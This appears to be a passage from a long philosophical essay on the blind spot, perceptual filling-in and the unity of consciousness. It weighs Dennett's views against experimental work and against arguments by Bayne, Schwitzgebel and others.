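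Dennett foresaw this reply and gave it to Otto, the imaginary critic in *Consciousness Explained*, whose speech he reprints in *Living on the Edge*. Otto accepts that his brain does not contain hundreds of sharp Marilyns, but he sees hundreds, so he concludes that they must be in his nonphysical mind. Dennett considers dualism hopeless because it gives researchers nothing to investigate, but this does not show where Otto's reasoning goes wrong. Otto has a point, because the seamlessness argument starts from a mismatch between brain and appearance, so another mismatch, even a large one, cannot refute it.

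The blind spot counts against Otto because we know the woman's eye sends no information about part of the sheet, which is why she would miss a dot there. If she has a nonphysical mind, it depends on her eye for information about the sheet, so it must either fail to register that anything is missing or add the missing pink itself. If failing to register a gap is enough to make the sheet look whole to a soul, it should be enough for a brain too, and we don't need the soul to explain the appearance. If her mind adds something, it might produce a real expanse of inner pink, or it might just take the sheet to be pink all over. The sheet would look unbroken to her either way, so its looking unbroken is no evidence for the inner expanse.

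This also affects premise 1, that the colour a person experiences is continuous. The premise could mean that the colour *appears* continuous, which nobody has a good reason to deny. But a brain state could present that appearance, so premise 3 fails. Premise 1 could instead mean that the experience itself really is continuous throughout. Premise 3 would then be much more plausible, since such an experience can hardly be identical with a collection of separate events. But introspection no longer supports premise 1 on this reading, because a person who merely failed to register any gaps would report the same thing. The argument needs one meaning of "continuous" that makes both premises true, and the blind spot makes it hard to find one.

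Dennett goes further at the end of *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, where he quotes the biologist Gerald Edelman's claim that "One of the most striking features of consciousness is its continuity". Dennett calls this "utterly wrong". In his view, consciousness is strikingly *dis*continuous, and its apparent continuity is also striking. He adds that scientists make a big mistake if they explain that appearance by saying that the brain fills in the gaps.

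The blind spot shows only that the input to vision has a gap, and perhaps that some of the brain's representations do too. To conclude that *consciousness* has a gap, Dennett also needs a view about what consciousness is. If consciousness is how things seem to a person, and the sheet seems unbroken to her, then Edelman was right, at least about this case. Dennett would answer that there is no inner appearance beyond her judgement that the sheet is unbroken. He imagines someone protesting that something really *seems* pink to them, and that they don't just *think* it seems pink. Dennett doubts that this protest has any coherent meaning. Because he finds nothing continuous in the brain and recognises no inner appearance beyond its judgements, he concludes that the continuity is only apparent.

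Most of Dennett's critics reject that step. Michael Lockwood, who had set out the grain problem, accepted in a review of the book that the wallpaper was "a concrete instance of an illusion of phenomenology". But he refused to generalise from it, because he thought judgements too thin and too intellectual to make up the whole of what it is like to see. Dennett replies that a single judgement can have any amount of content, perhaps more than a library of books could express, and that he does not mean something like a short sentence that people say to themselves. That helps explain how judgements could capture the detail of seeing, but it doesn't obviously answer Sellars's rejoinder about the difference between seeing and thinking.

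The objection to the seamlessness argument holds whichever side of this dispute is right. Even if seeing pink involves far more than judging, the blind spot gives a reason to deny that an unbroken appearance requires an unbroken expanse somewhere in the viewer.

### Left and right are still seen together

Suppose that Mary, waiting at the red light, closes her left eye and looks at the lamp. Ten metres away, her blind spot covers an area about a metre wide, enough to hide a protester's head and shoulders. She doesn't notice the gap. She still sees the marchers to the left of it together with the marchers to the right, and hears the song while seeing both. Premise 1 of the togetherness argument, that a person has many experiences together, is therefore as well supported as it was with both eyes open. Premise 2 is that no composite could have many experiences together, and a gap in what Mary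 sees doesn't show that one could. So the blind spot doesn't directly undermine the togetherness argument.

The case also shows that the bodily parts that register two things do not have to touch for a person to experience those things together. Light from the two groups of marchers falls on parts of the retina separated by an insensitive patch, yet Mary sees the groups together. This gives a materialist little support, because hardly anyone thinks that experiences come together in the retina, and Clarke had already denied that contact between the parts would make any difference.

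The blind spot could still weaken the argument indirectly, by making us trust introspection less. How much it does so depends on what Mary gets wrong. If asked, she would probably say that she could see everything in front of her that wasn't hidden behind something else. She would be wrong about the street and her eye, but she might not be wrong about how the street *looks* to her, and premise 1 of the togetherness argument is about how things are for her in that sense.

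Other experiments suggest that people also overestimate how much of a scene they take in. *Get Real* (Dennett, 1994) describes one by John Grimes, who asked people to study photographs for a test and to press a button if they saw anything change. A computer connected to an eye-tracker altered the picture while their eyes were jumping from one point to another. Most people did not press the button when two cowboys on a bench exchanged heads, and half missed a bright blue lake turning black. Dennett concludes that the rich detail people seem to have "in here" is mostly out in the world, where they can look it up when they need it.

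His opponent in that exchange, the philosopher Fred Dretske, held that two experiences can differ without the person noticing the difference. On that view, the viewers may have experienced the blue lake and then the black one without comparing them. Grimes's results do not rule this out, since a person must retain the first colour to report a change, and may experience more than she retains. The same difficulty arose with Sperling's letters. In either case, the experiment concerns how much detail an experience has and how long the detail lasts, and a person could still have two blurred and fleeting experiences together.

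Crawford draws a much larger conclusion from the debate over filling-in. He thinks that vision produces fragments of information as different parts of the brain need them, rather than a complete picture for an inner viewer, and he infers that the mind is "a highly disunified, active process of inquiry". Even if he is right about the fragments, he seems to move too quickly from how the brain represents a scene to what the person experiences. A brain that stores its information about the crowd in many places might still give Mary one experience of the crowd, just as a colour-by-numbers drawing can represent one parrot with many separate numbers. Crawford would still need to show that phenomenal unity requires the fragments to come together in a single representation.

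A better argument from the blind spot against premise 1 is that failing to notice a gap is different from noticing that there isn't one. Likewise, failing to notice that two experiences are separate is different from noticing that they are together. If nothing in Mary's brain checks whether her experiences are phenomenally unified, some of them could fail to be unified without her sensing that anything was wrong. This is a good reason to be cautious about the unity thesis, which covers *all* of a subject's experiences, including the many she pays no attention to.

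The togetherness argument needs only two experiences, however, and Mary can attend to the song and the crowd at once. When she does, her judgement that she has both experiences together seems to be more than a failure to notice a division. A sceptic can reply that her brain has merely labelled them "together", as it labels the wallpaper "more Marilyns". But to apply that label, her brain would have to use information about both the song and the crowd in one judgement. The sceptic therefore has to grant at least access unity, though the togetherness argument needs more than that.

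The blind spot shows how experiences might seem unified without being so, but it gives us little reason to think that Mary's experiences are like that. We know there is a gap in her vision because anatomists have found the optic disc and because dots disappear when their images fall on it. The sceptic would need comparable evidence that Mary does not have her experiences of hearing the song and seeing the crowd together, and the blind spot doesn't provide it.

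## Experiments on how the brain treats the blind spot

In *Filling in*, a well-known reply to Dennett, Patricia Churchland and V. S. Ramachandran start, as he does, from how little of a scene people see sharply. They add that at arm's length the two eyes' views fuse crisply only within a zone a few centimetres deep. But they disagree with him about what happens when information is missing. They think the brain interpolates, meaning it works out from the surroundings what the missing patch should contain, and then represents that content visually. Crawford sums up their thesis as "perceptual, not conceptual" and reports their complaint that Dennett prejudges neurobiological data that nobody has yet collected.

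The disagreement can be tested because of how the brain maps the retina. In the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain, neighbouring cells receive signals from neighbouring points on the retina. The cells in the part of this map that corresponds to the right eye's blind spot get direct signals only from the left eye. If a person closes the left eye, these cells get no direct signals from either eye, so any response they make to a picture must come by way of other cells in the brain.

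If the brain constructs a representation of the missing patch, cells in the part of the visual map that covers the patch, or in the matching part of a later map, should respond, and their responses should change with what the person sees. The representation should also have some of the effects that signals from the eye have, such as leaving an aftereffect. If the brain only labels a larger region "pink", nothing in particular has to happen in that part of the map. Both sides expect people to see pink in the gap, so showing that they do is not enough to decide between the two views.

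Many demonstrations at the blind spot are inconclusive for this reason. Scientific American describes an X made of a long green line and a short red one. A viewer who aims the blind spot at the crossing point usually sees only the long line continue across it, although she would see the short line continue if it were alone. The process therefore takes account of a line's whole length, not just what borders the gap. In another demonstration, the blind spot falls on the hole of a yellow doughnut, which then looks like a disc. If the doughnut is one of many, most people see a disc among rings. Ramachandran has stressed that the disc stands out readily, which items usually do only when they differ from the others in some basic visual feature. But a brain that had labelled one item "disc" and the others "ring" might pick out the disc just as quickly.

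### A grey square that fades into twinkling noise

Ramachandran and Gregory (1991), in *Perceptual filling in of artificially induced scotomas in human vision*, looked for better evidence by creating temporary scotomas (blind patches in the visual field) in people with normal sight. Four viewers, who did not know what to expect, stared at a point about 6 degrees from a grey square 1.5 degrees wide. The square lay on a background of twinkling spots, like an untuned television screen, with the same average brightness. After an average of 5.04 seconds, over 40 trials, the square vanished from view and the viewers saw twinkling in its place. Often the twinkling crept in from the edges over two or three seconds, which suggested to Ramachandran and Gregory that the brain was actively doing something.

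The square probably disappears because cells that detect its border respond less and less while the border stays still on the retina. Pessoa and colleagues describe a 1963 experiment in which John Krauskopf showed people a green disc inside a red ring and kept the border between them fixed on the retina as the eye moved. People saw one large red disc, although green light was still coming from the middle. What people see inside a region evidently depends a great deal on signals from its edge.

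Ramachandran and Gregory then showed viewers a grey square with drifting black dots on a pink background with twinkling black dots. The pink filled the square after 2.83 seconds on average, but the twinkling dots replaced the drifting ones only after 4.05 seconds. In between, the viewers saw dots drifting over pink, a combination that was not on the screen. Colour and texture may therefore have separate filling-in mechanisms.

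The strongest evidence against Dennett came from an aftereffect. Once the square had filled in, the experimenters replaced the whole display with plain grey. Viewers then saw a twinkling patch where the square had been, which lasted 2.44 seconds on average. When the experimenters slowed the background from about 30 changes a second to about 10, the patch also twinkled more slowly. They concluded that the brain had built up a changing representation of the twinkling in that part of the visual field, which outlasted the display. They also mention that the surrounding region may have adapted to the twinkling and induced it in the patch. On either explanation, the brain does more than fail to notice that something is missing, since that failure could not make a plain grey screen seem to twinkle.

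The aftereffect is harder to reconcile with Dennett's other proposal, that the brain labels the whole area "more twinkling", but does not refute it. The label would cover the background too, yet only the patch went on twinkling. Dennett could say that the brain relabels the background at once because the screen has changed there, whereas the square keeps its old label because it was grey all along. But the brain would then need a label for the square alone, which is close to the separate representation that Churchland and Ramachandran believe in.

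Another variation fits Dennett's view better. When the background was typewritten text, all four viewers saw text fill the square, but none could read it. A label such as "more text" would produce this result. But small letters are hard to read away from the centre of gaze anyway, which weakens the evidence for labels.

A faded square differs from the natural blind spot because the eye still sends signals from the square's location. When the experimenters swapped a vanished square for one slightly to its left or right, the viewers saw it move, and they named the direction correctly in 75 of 80 trials. The brain had therefore kept information about a square that nobody could see. Ramachandran and Gregory tested the natural blind spot once, with a thick red ring whose inner edge just overlapped it. The ring looked like a solid disc, but when they drew several thin red rings around it, the blind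 spot seemed to fill with rings.

Other results are also reasons not to generalise from one kind of gap to another. Ramachandran and Gregory added in a note that patients with small patches of retinal damage filled in plain colours and motionless noise but not twinkling noise, which was the main pattern the two researchers used in their own experiments. Revina and Maus (2020), in *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot*, found stronger filling-in at the blind spot than at artificial gaps. For a 2025 conference abstract, *Perceptual Filling-in of Motion Speed at the Physiological Blind Spot*, participants judged which of two patches of moving stripes was faster, to test whether people also fill in speed. If people did not fill in speed, the results should have been the same for the right and left eyes. They differed for only one of three stripe widths,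 so people may fill in speed weakly or only under some conditions.

### Activity in the map of the blind spot

In experiments published in 2000, Hidehiko Komatsu and colleagues recorded from single cells in the blind-spot region of V1 in awake monkeys. They showed the monkeys large, uniform patches that covered the blind spot. People see such patches as unbroken. Some of the cells responded, mostly cells in the deeper layers of the cortex, even though the eye in use could not have sent them a direct signal from the blind spot. Many of these cells also responded to stimuli outside the blind spot, which may be how information about the surroundings reached them.

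A response to a large patch might have nothing to do with what the animal sees, so in 2005 Masayuki Matsumoto and Komatsu tested whether the responses followed perception. They fixed one end of a bar outside the blind spot and moved the other end further and further across it. Human viewers of similar bars reported no change in length while the moving end was inside the blind spot. As soon as it emerged on the far side, they saw a complete bar that was suddenly much longer. At the same point, some cells in the monkeys' V1 increased their activity by much more than the small extra length of bar detected by the retina would explain. The monkeys could not describe what they saw, so the match with perception depends on the human reports.

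Peter De Weerd and colleagues had found something similar for artificial gaps in 1995. They showed monkeys a textured screen with a blank square over the part of the scene that a cell responded to. In V2 and V3, the areas that follow V1, many cells became more active over several seconds, as if the texture were spreading into the square. The increase took about as long as people take to see such a square fill in.

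Brain scanning in people has given mixed results. In 2005 Ming Meng, David Remus and Frank Tong showed viewers a pattern of faint moving stripes with a wide blank gap. People often see ghostly stripes continue through the gap. The scans showed extra activity in the parts of V1 and V2 that represent the gap, even when the viewers were attending to something else. They also showed the two eyes competing pictures, which made the ghostly stripes come and go while the display stayed the same, and the activity rose and fell with the ghostly stripes. This is better evidence than a comparison of two displays, because a change in the picture could not have caused the change in activity.

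Frans Cornelissen and colleagues got a different result in 2006. They made a grey surface appear to grow lighter and darker by changing only the area around it. If the brain fills in brightness point by point, activity in the part of the map that represents the surface should have changed along with its appearance. They found no such change in V1 or neighbouring maps, for either brightness or colour. They attributed what looked like activity inside the surface to long-range responses to its edges. A scanner averages over very many cells, so the experiment could have missed a weak signal or one that only a few cells carry. Still, the result is a serious problem for generalising from stripes and textures to uniform colours.

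### Completion, spreading activity and the look of a surface

In their 1998 review, Pessoa and colleagues separated several claims that people often confuse when they speak of filling-in. Their example is two grey rectangles, side by side, that reflect the same amount of light except near their shared border, where one gets slightly lighter and the other slightly darker. People see two even rectangles, one lighter than the other, which is an example of perceptual completion. A further claim is that signals from the border spread across the brain's map of the visual field until activity has changed throughout the areas for both rectangles. A still stronger claim is that each rectangle looks even because activity at some final stage has become even. Only this last claim expresses analytic isomorphism, the doctrine that brain activity must match what a person sees.

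Pessoa and colleagues thought the evidence for spreading activity was good for brightness. It includes a 1991 experiment by Michael Paradiso and Ken Nakayama, in which people saw a bright disc flash briefly, followed a fraction of a second later by a thin ring that would have fitted inside it. The area within the ring often looked dark, as though the ring had stopped brightness spreading inwards from the disc's edge. The further the ring was from that edge, the later it could appear and still have this effect. Paradiso and Nakayama estimated that brightness spreads at 110 to 150 degrees of the visual field per second. At that speed, an evenly bright disc would fill in a few hundredths of a second, whereas a fading square takes seconds, so the two processes are probably different.

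Later recordings and scans support some of these claims better than others. Cells in the map of the blind spot respond when a bar or an even patch covers it, which counts against Dennett if he meant that the brain always ignores the gap. There is also reasonable evidence that activity reaches the map of a gap in stripes or texture. But a cell can become active without activity spreading to it from neighbouring cells, since the signal might come from a later area that already has information about the whole scene. Ramachandran and Gregory themselves suggested such feedback as one explanation of their results. For the brightness and colour of surfaces, the timing experiment favours spreading, but the scans by Cornelissen and colleagues do not.

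None of these experiments shows that spreading activity makes a surface look continuous. The scans of ghostly stripes come closest, because activity in V1 and V2 changed along with what people saw, but later areas may have produced both the experience and the extra activity in V1 and V2. To support that claim, researchers would have to make the activity uneven without changing anything else, and find that the surface then looked uneven too. Pessoa and colleagues recommended giving up the search for a single final stage whose activity matches the experience, and the later results don't require resuming it.

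Behaviour can show how people treat filled-in content, even if it doesn't show how the brain produces it. In 2017 Benedikt Ehinger and colleagues showed people two striped patches and asked them to choose the one with unbroken stripes, rather than one with a small inset of stripes at right angles. One patch lay over a blind spot, where an inset would have been invisible. On the crucial trials neither patch had an inset and both looked unbroken. People tended to choose the patch over the blind spot, even though the other was the sensible choice, since it was the only one whose middle they could see.

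The people in this experiment evidently trusted filled-in stripes at least as much as real ones. Dennett could say that nothing in the brain registers the missing input, and Churchland and Ramachandran could say that a constructed representation works like one from the eye. Neither explanation shows why people *preferred* the filled-in patch. People also do not seem to check such patches by looking at them directly. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists a 2025 paper by Cemre Baykan and Alexander Schütz titled *Eye movements do not preferentially test inferences in the blind spot*.

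### The INTREPID experiment on distances across the blind spot

A newer experiment examines how much space people experience in the blind spot, rather than what they see there. It is part of INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments and write down their predictions in advance. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which tests three theories of consciousness against one another.

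Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a system. Its supporters think that space feels extended because neurons in the early visual maps form a grid and can affect one another in certain ways. On this view, the connections matter even where the neurons are not firing. The connections differ in the blind-spot region, and less cortex corresponds to it, so a person should experience less space there. Two dots on opposite sides of the blind spot should therefore look closer together than they are.

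The other two theories are forms of *predictive processing*, the view that perception relies on an internal model that the brain adjusts to reduce errors in its predictions. According to active inference, which Karl Friston defends, a conscious creature also plans actions, such as eye movements, that will reduce its uncertainty. Its model represents the layout of the world and not the anatomy of the eye, so distances should look normal, but judgements about them should be less consistent near the blind spot, where the model has poorer information. Cyriel Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism holds that the experience of space comes from combining vision with signals about the position of the eyes, head and body. Information from around the blind spot should largely make up for what is missing, but incomplete information from across it might still make distances look slightly shorter.

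| Theory | Apparent distance across the blind spot | Consistency of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Shorter (medium confidence) | Lower, though for reasons outside the theory (medium confidence) |
| Active inference | Unchanged (medium confidence) | Lower (medium confidence) |
| Neurorepresentationalism | Unchanged or slightly shorter (high confidence) | Unchanged or slightly lower (medium confidence) |

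In the main task, a participant looks at a central cross, sees two pairs of dots, one shortly after the other, and says which pair is closer together. One pair has a fixed separation and on some trials lies across the blind spot, with each dot at least a degree outside its edge so that the dots do not set off filling-in. The experimenters aim for a gap of about 2 degrees on each side, so for a blind spot 6 degrees wide the dots would be roughly 10 degrees apart. The other pair lies above or below, and a computer changes its separation in half-degree steps according to the participant's answers, to find the point at which the two separations look equal. If a pair 9.5 degrees apart looks as widely spaced as the 10-degree pair across the blind spot, the apparent distance has shrunk by 5 per cent. The spread of the answers shows how consistent the participant's judgements are.

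Red and green glasses let the experimenters show the dots to one eye at a time, so the same two dots can appear either to an eye that has its blind spot between them or to an eye that sees everything there. An eye-tracker stops the trial if the participant looks more than 2 degrees away from the cross. In two further tasks, participants match the size of a circle drawn around the blind spot and judge which way a moving dot's path curves when it passes nearby. The experimenters plan to test 32 people in each experiment, at laboratories in Glasgow and Toronto.

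Earlier results are not encouraging for IIT. In the 1990s Srimant Tripathy (now a member of the INTREPID team) and colleagues measured apparent length and alignment across the blind spot to find out whether the visual system stitches the edges of the gap together. Stitching would have caused a large shrinkage, but they found little or no distortion. A small shrinkage remains possible, and IIT's supporters did not say how large it should be, so if the experimenters find none, the supporters can suggest that it was too small to detect. Neurorepresentationalism is even harder to refute here, because it is compatible with either no change or a modest one. An apparent increase in distance would be unexpected under all three theories.

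No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Abbatecola and colleagues expected them by the end of 2025, but data collection was still under way according to their protocol, published in January 2026. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment on patients with damage to the early visual cortex, where data collection was also continuing in November. This experiment may be a more powerful test because the patients have lost part of the map itself, while a healthy person's blind-spot region still has neurons and receives signals from the other eye. If IIT is right, the damage should have destroyed part of the patients' experienced space, so they should underestimate distances across the gap. Previous researchers had reported that things spanning such a gap can look compressed,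 but they directly tested only two patients and did not take precise measurements.

Even a clear result would not decide between the theories by itself. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the core of a theory from the auxiliary assumptions that connect it with an experiment. If distances looked normal, for example, Tononi could keep the claim that experience is a causal structure and give up the assumption that V1 contains the part of that structure responsible for space. The collaboration therefore plans to combine the results of all its experiments into a numerical measure of how well each theory predicted them.

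### What follows for the seamlessness argument

If the brain does fill in the blind spot, the blind spot is no longer a clear counterexample to premise 3 of the seamlessness argument, that an experience identical with a brain state would have that state's grain. But how the brain fills it in does not fit the premise well. Only some of the cells that Komatsu's group recorded in the blind-spot region responded, so even a filled-in stretch of the map is unlikely to be evenly active. In Ramachandran and Gregory's experiment, the pink reached the square more than a second before the twinkling did. Viewers ended up seeing one unbroken surface, though separate processes had apparently supplied its colour and texture. If the look of a surface had to match the make-up of the process behind it, it would be hard to explain why the surface did not look like two things.

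If the brain does not fill in the blind spot, the counterexample stands, and something similar might be true of surfaces that people see perfectly well. Pessoa and colleagues point out that cells in the visual cortex generally respond to edges and other changes, not to the middle of an even region. If Cornelissen and colleagues are right, the brain's early maps contain no even expanse of activity for the middle of any coloured surface, including Sellars's ice cube. Crawford argues against believers in filling-in that if we infer it wherever things look more complete than the signals from the eye, we must say that the brain fills in virtually everything we see.

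INTREPID might give defenders of premise 3 more support. If the dots do look closer together across the blind spot, a difference in the brain's wiring will have changed how space is experienced. That would be evidence that the structure of an experience follows the structure of its physical basis more closely than Dennett supposes. But the participants would still see no hole between the dots, so a gap in the physical basis would have changed the experience without making it look any less continuous.

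## Everyday experience: whether introspection finds unity or creates it

Premise 1 of the togetherness argument, that a person has many experiences together, rests on what people find when they look inward. Mary attends to the song and the crowd, and finds that she is experiencing both at once. But the act of attending to her experience might change what she is trying to observe.

In *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience*, Schwitzgebel (2024) develops this worry with his own example of a man driving a familiar route while absorbed in a philosophical problem. The man sees the road, feels his hands on the wheel, and thinks about the problem. When the road bends, he adjusts his hands, but the road hardly affects his philosophical thinking. If he now asks himself whether he is having these experiences together, it will probably seem obvious that he is. By then, though, he is no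 longer absorbed. His answer describes his experience while he is examining it, so he still doesn't know whether he was having the experiences together before he asked.

Schwitzgebel compares this to the mistake of a four-year-old who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever she checks. Opening the door turns on the light. Similarly, asking "Are these together?" might lead the driver to represent himself as seeing the road *while* feeling the wheel *while* thinking, and that representation might join the experiences. Before he asked, they may only have been happening in him at the same time.

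Memory is not much help. If the driver tries to recall the moment just before he asked, he was probably already wondering about unity. If he goes back several minutes, he will have forgotten much of his experience and may fill in what his theories imply was there. The best method may be to carry a device that beeps at random and consider after each beep what was happening just before it. Schwitzgebel tried this a few times in one week and found the question hard. A person may remember clearly that he saw the road, felt the wheel and had the thought, without remembering whether he had them together. Recalling them together now doesn't settle it, just as holding three balls in one hand doesn't show that they were together a moment ago.

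Schwitzgebel's own impression was that his experience consisted of only loosely joined strands. This is weak evidence, since he had thought of the idea just a week earlier, and he himself argues that theory easily distorts such reports. One of his readers had the opposite impression, that experience is always unified and introspection breaks it up.

He also has an argument that does not rely on introspection. People may have a dozen kinds of experience at once, including the feel of their shoes, background noise, hunger, a mood and a train of thought. The processes behind these influence one another but run fairly independently, and psychologists have not found a process that constantly combines them all. Some theories of consciousness would supply such a process. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its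 systems at once. But this leads to unity only if the workspace also combines its contents into a single representation, which is a further claim.

Some evidence about driving points the same way. De Haan and colleagues (2021) hold in *Singularity and consciousness* that people who listen to the radio do not integrate what they hear with what they see. They cite a 2016 experiment in which Shuntaro Sasai and colleagues scanned people in a driving simulator. The brain networks for driving and for listening were less closely linked when the drivers heard a radio show than when they heard directions. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the *contents* are not integrated, while a single subject still has both experiences. This leaves open whether the experiences are phenomenally unified. Schwitzgebel can infer loosely joined experiences from loosely linked processes only if he assumes that phenomenal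 unity depends on that kind of integration. Many materialists would find this assumption plausible, but a dualist need not accept it.

### Bayne's argument from introspection

The unity thesis covers all of a subject's experiences at every moment, including those of the absorbed driver. In the chapter *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, Bayne (2010) thinks that introspection is the main source of the thesis's appeal, and examines how much introspection supports it.

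1. When a person introspects, she judges that all her current experiences are phenomenally unified.
2. This judgement is probably correct.
3. Her experiences are probably unified in the same way when she is not introspecting.
4. Other people's experiences probably have the same structure as hers.
5. So, probably, all the experiences that any person has at one time are phenomenally unified.

The conclusion is weaker than the unity thesis as philosophers usually state it, because a generalisation from cases cannot show that unity is *necessary*. Bayne himself claims only that the argument makes a respectable case.

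Step 2 faces the objection that introspection misleads people about how much they experience. People can tell at a glance how many objects they see only if there are about four or fewer. They can pick out at most four odours in a mixture, have great difficulty separating three or more voices, and make errors more than 30 per cent of the time when telling apart three or more touches. If Mary believes that she takes in far more than this, she may be wrong about her own experience. Bayne replies that these tasks require counting or identifying things as well as experiencing them. He also points out that someone can be wrong about how much they experience without being wrong about how it is arranged. He describes his own experience as a small focus, usually involving two or three senses at most, with a vague surround of mood, posture and stray thoughts. Such an experience could be as unified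 as a much richer one.

Another objection is that experiences may not be unified if a person cannot introspect them together. In Sperling's experiment, a viewer can examine her experience of one column of letters, or of another, but perhaps not both at once. Bayne thinks a better explanation is that the two columns together contain too much information to introspect at once. This is reasonable, though it means step 1 is not quite true of such a viewer. She cannot observe that all her experiences are together, and has to infer it for some of them.

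Step 4 generalises from a single case, which is sometimes a mistake. Bayne likes Vegemite, but it does not follow that everybody does. If a substance poisons him, though, it will probably poison other people too, because human bodies react to poisons similarly. He expects the structure of consciousness to be more like the reaction to poison, since it probably depends on deep and stable features of the mind. He adds that people don't have to rely on their own case alone, because others can introspect and report what they find.

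The refrigerator light problem arises at step 3, and Bayne discussed it under that name fourteen years before Schwitzgebel's essay. He replies that people are almost always introspecting at least a little. Even when they attend to the world, they have a background sense that they are seeing, daydreaming or thinking hard, and that these experiences belong together. He also argues that we can reasonably worry about the refrigerator light only because we know that designers fit refrigerators with switches, and that we have no comparable reason to think introspection produces unity. Bayne suspects that introspection evolved late and was added to older mechanisms for perceiving the world and the body, which had already unified an animal's experiences.

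Schwitzgebel's self-representation might be the switch that Bayne says we have no reason to believe in, but nobody has shown that it joins experiences together. If people are always dimly aware of their experiences as belonging together, as Bayne suggests, this background awareness might be what unifies them. The unity thesis could then be true even if introspection creates unity. But a driver lost in thought cannot check whether such awareness continues.

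Bayne thinks the most serious challenge is that unity might depend on something that usually accompanies introspection, such as working memory or the ability to think about oneself. Unity would then be most likely to fail in delirium, dreams or dementia, when people are least able to report on it. He has a hunch that unity is more basic than these abilities, but because it is only a hunch, he concedes that the inference to the unity thesis is "open to question". The absorbed driver is awake and healthy, so he is a better case for Bayne than a delirious patient, but the argument still gives us less reason to be confident about him than about a person who is examining her experience.

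### Hill's missing experience

The unity thesis has two parts. In *Unity Mereology and Connectivity*, the philosopher Farid Masrour words it as the claim that a subject's simultaneous states are unified, "and thus" a single conscious state includes them all. Mary might accept that she hears the song together with seeing the crowd, but still doubt that she has a further experience that contains everything else.

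Christopher Hill reports finding no such all-inclusive experience in himself, which bears on the second part. Bayne's view also faces an objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about what such an experience would be *of*. If we distinguish experiences partly by their objects, then seeing a crowd and hearing a song are different experiences because a crowd is not a song. An all-inclusive experience would then need an all-inclusive object, which is hard to find. Mary's surroundings might be the object that covers the crowd, the song and the warm wheel, since she experiences them all as located in one space. But her thought that it is a good day is not located anywhere in the street.

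Bayne answered Hill and Masrour in *Replies to commentators* (2014). According to the encyclopedia, he simply says that we can find the experience when we introspect. This disagreement should worry anyone who relies on the argument from introspection, whoever is right. If Hill has an all-inclusive experience but cannot find it, a careful philosopher can misjudge the structure of his own consciousness while examining it, and step 2 is less secure. If neither man has one, Bayne's judgement is mistaken. If one has it and the other does not, people differ in the structure of their experience, and step 4 fails.

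Hill's report is a much weaker objection to the togetherness argument, which needs only two experiences. He says he cannot find a total experience, but he does not deny that he sometimes sees one thing while hearing another.

### A red spot that turns green

Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne reject the idea of a single stream of experience that introspection could describe correctly or incorrectly. Their main example is an illusion of movement. If two small spots light up in quick succession, a short distance apart, people usually see one spot move from the first position to the second. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau tried it and published the results in 1976. When a green spot followed a red one, people saw a red spot start moving and abruptly turn green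 about halfway.

The green spot appeared 200 milliseconds after the red one, and until then the brain had no information about where the spot would "go" or what colour it would turn. Yet people reported seeing the movement and the change of colour before the green spot appeared. In *Time and the observer*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) describe two ways this could happen.

On the account they call *Stalinesque*, after Stalin's show trials, the brain delays the experience until it has information about both spots. It then makes up the movement between them, and the person is conscious only of this edited version. On the *Orwellian* account, named after the officials in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite old records, the person is first conscious of a still red spot and then of a still green one. A moment later, her brain replaces her memory of this with a false one of movement.

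Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no fact about whether the Stalinesque or the Orwellian account is correct, because both fit everything that people say and do, and the experience would feel the same to the person either way. Suppose people were asked to press a button as soon as they were conscious of a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that they would press just as quickly whether or not a green spot followed. A defender of the Stalinesque account can reconcile this with a delay in consciousness by saying that the brain started the button press before the person was conscious of anything. The Orwellian can equally explain away a person's insistence that she saw the spot moving from the start.

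The two accounts differ only if the brain has a finishing line and whatever crosses it becomes conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne call the place beyond this line the *Cartesian Theater*, because materialists who believe in it have given up Descartes's soul but kept the place where he thought it watched the world. In their alternative, the *Multiple Drafts* model, different parts of the brain identify colour, shape and movement at different times. The brain keeps revising the results, and some of them affect what a person says, remembers or does. People may describe their experience differently depending on when they are asked, and none of these descriptions is the definitive one.

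The model also applies to seeing and hearing. Suppose a protester ten metres from Mary bangs a drum. The sound takes about 30 milliseconds to reach her, but her brain processes sounds about 30 milliseconds faster than sights, so she could react to both at about the same time. Experimenters measure such reactions by timing button presses, which give them a single point outside the brain at which to compare the two signals. Inside the brain, the sight might reach one group of cells first, while the sound might reach another group first. So if Mary experiences the sight and sound of the drumbeat together, the two signals need not have arrived together anywhere in her brain.

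Dennett and Kinsbourne explain how this is possible with the example of the British Empire before the telegraph. British soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, fifteen days after diplomats in Belgium had signed a truce. A commander in Calcutta might have heard about the battle first, but he could learn the right order from the dates on the letters, without having them delivered again in that order. In the same way, a brain can represent one event as earlier than another, or two events as simultaneous, whatever order it receives the information in. The represented time is part of the content, and it need not match the time at which the vehicle, the brain state carrying that content, occurs.

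Defenders of the togetherness argument can accept much of this. Leibniz and Hasker also thought that Mary's experiences do not all come together in any part of her brain, and they took this as a reason to believe in a subject that is not made of parts. Dennett and Kinsbourne agree with them about the brain, but deny that anything has to come together anywhere.

The colour-changing spot is not strong evidence for that denial. The two accounts disagree about what a person experienced in a fifth of a second, and Dennett and Kinsbourne allow that the difference between changing an experience and changing the memory of it is clear enough over longer periods. Mary can listen to a held note for three seconds while watching the crowd. Even if there are no facts about what she experienced from one millisecond to the next, that is no reason for her to doubt that she had both experiences. One of the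 two accounts may also be correct even though no experiment could tell us which. To rule this out, Dennett and Kinsbourne have to assume that an experience is nothing more than its effects on what a person can say, remember and do.

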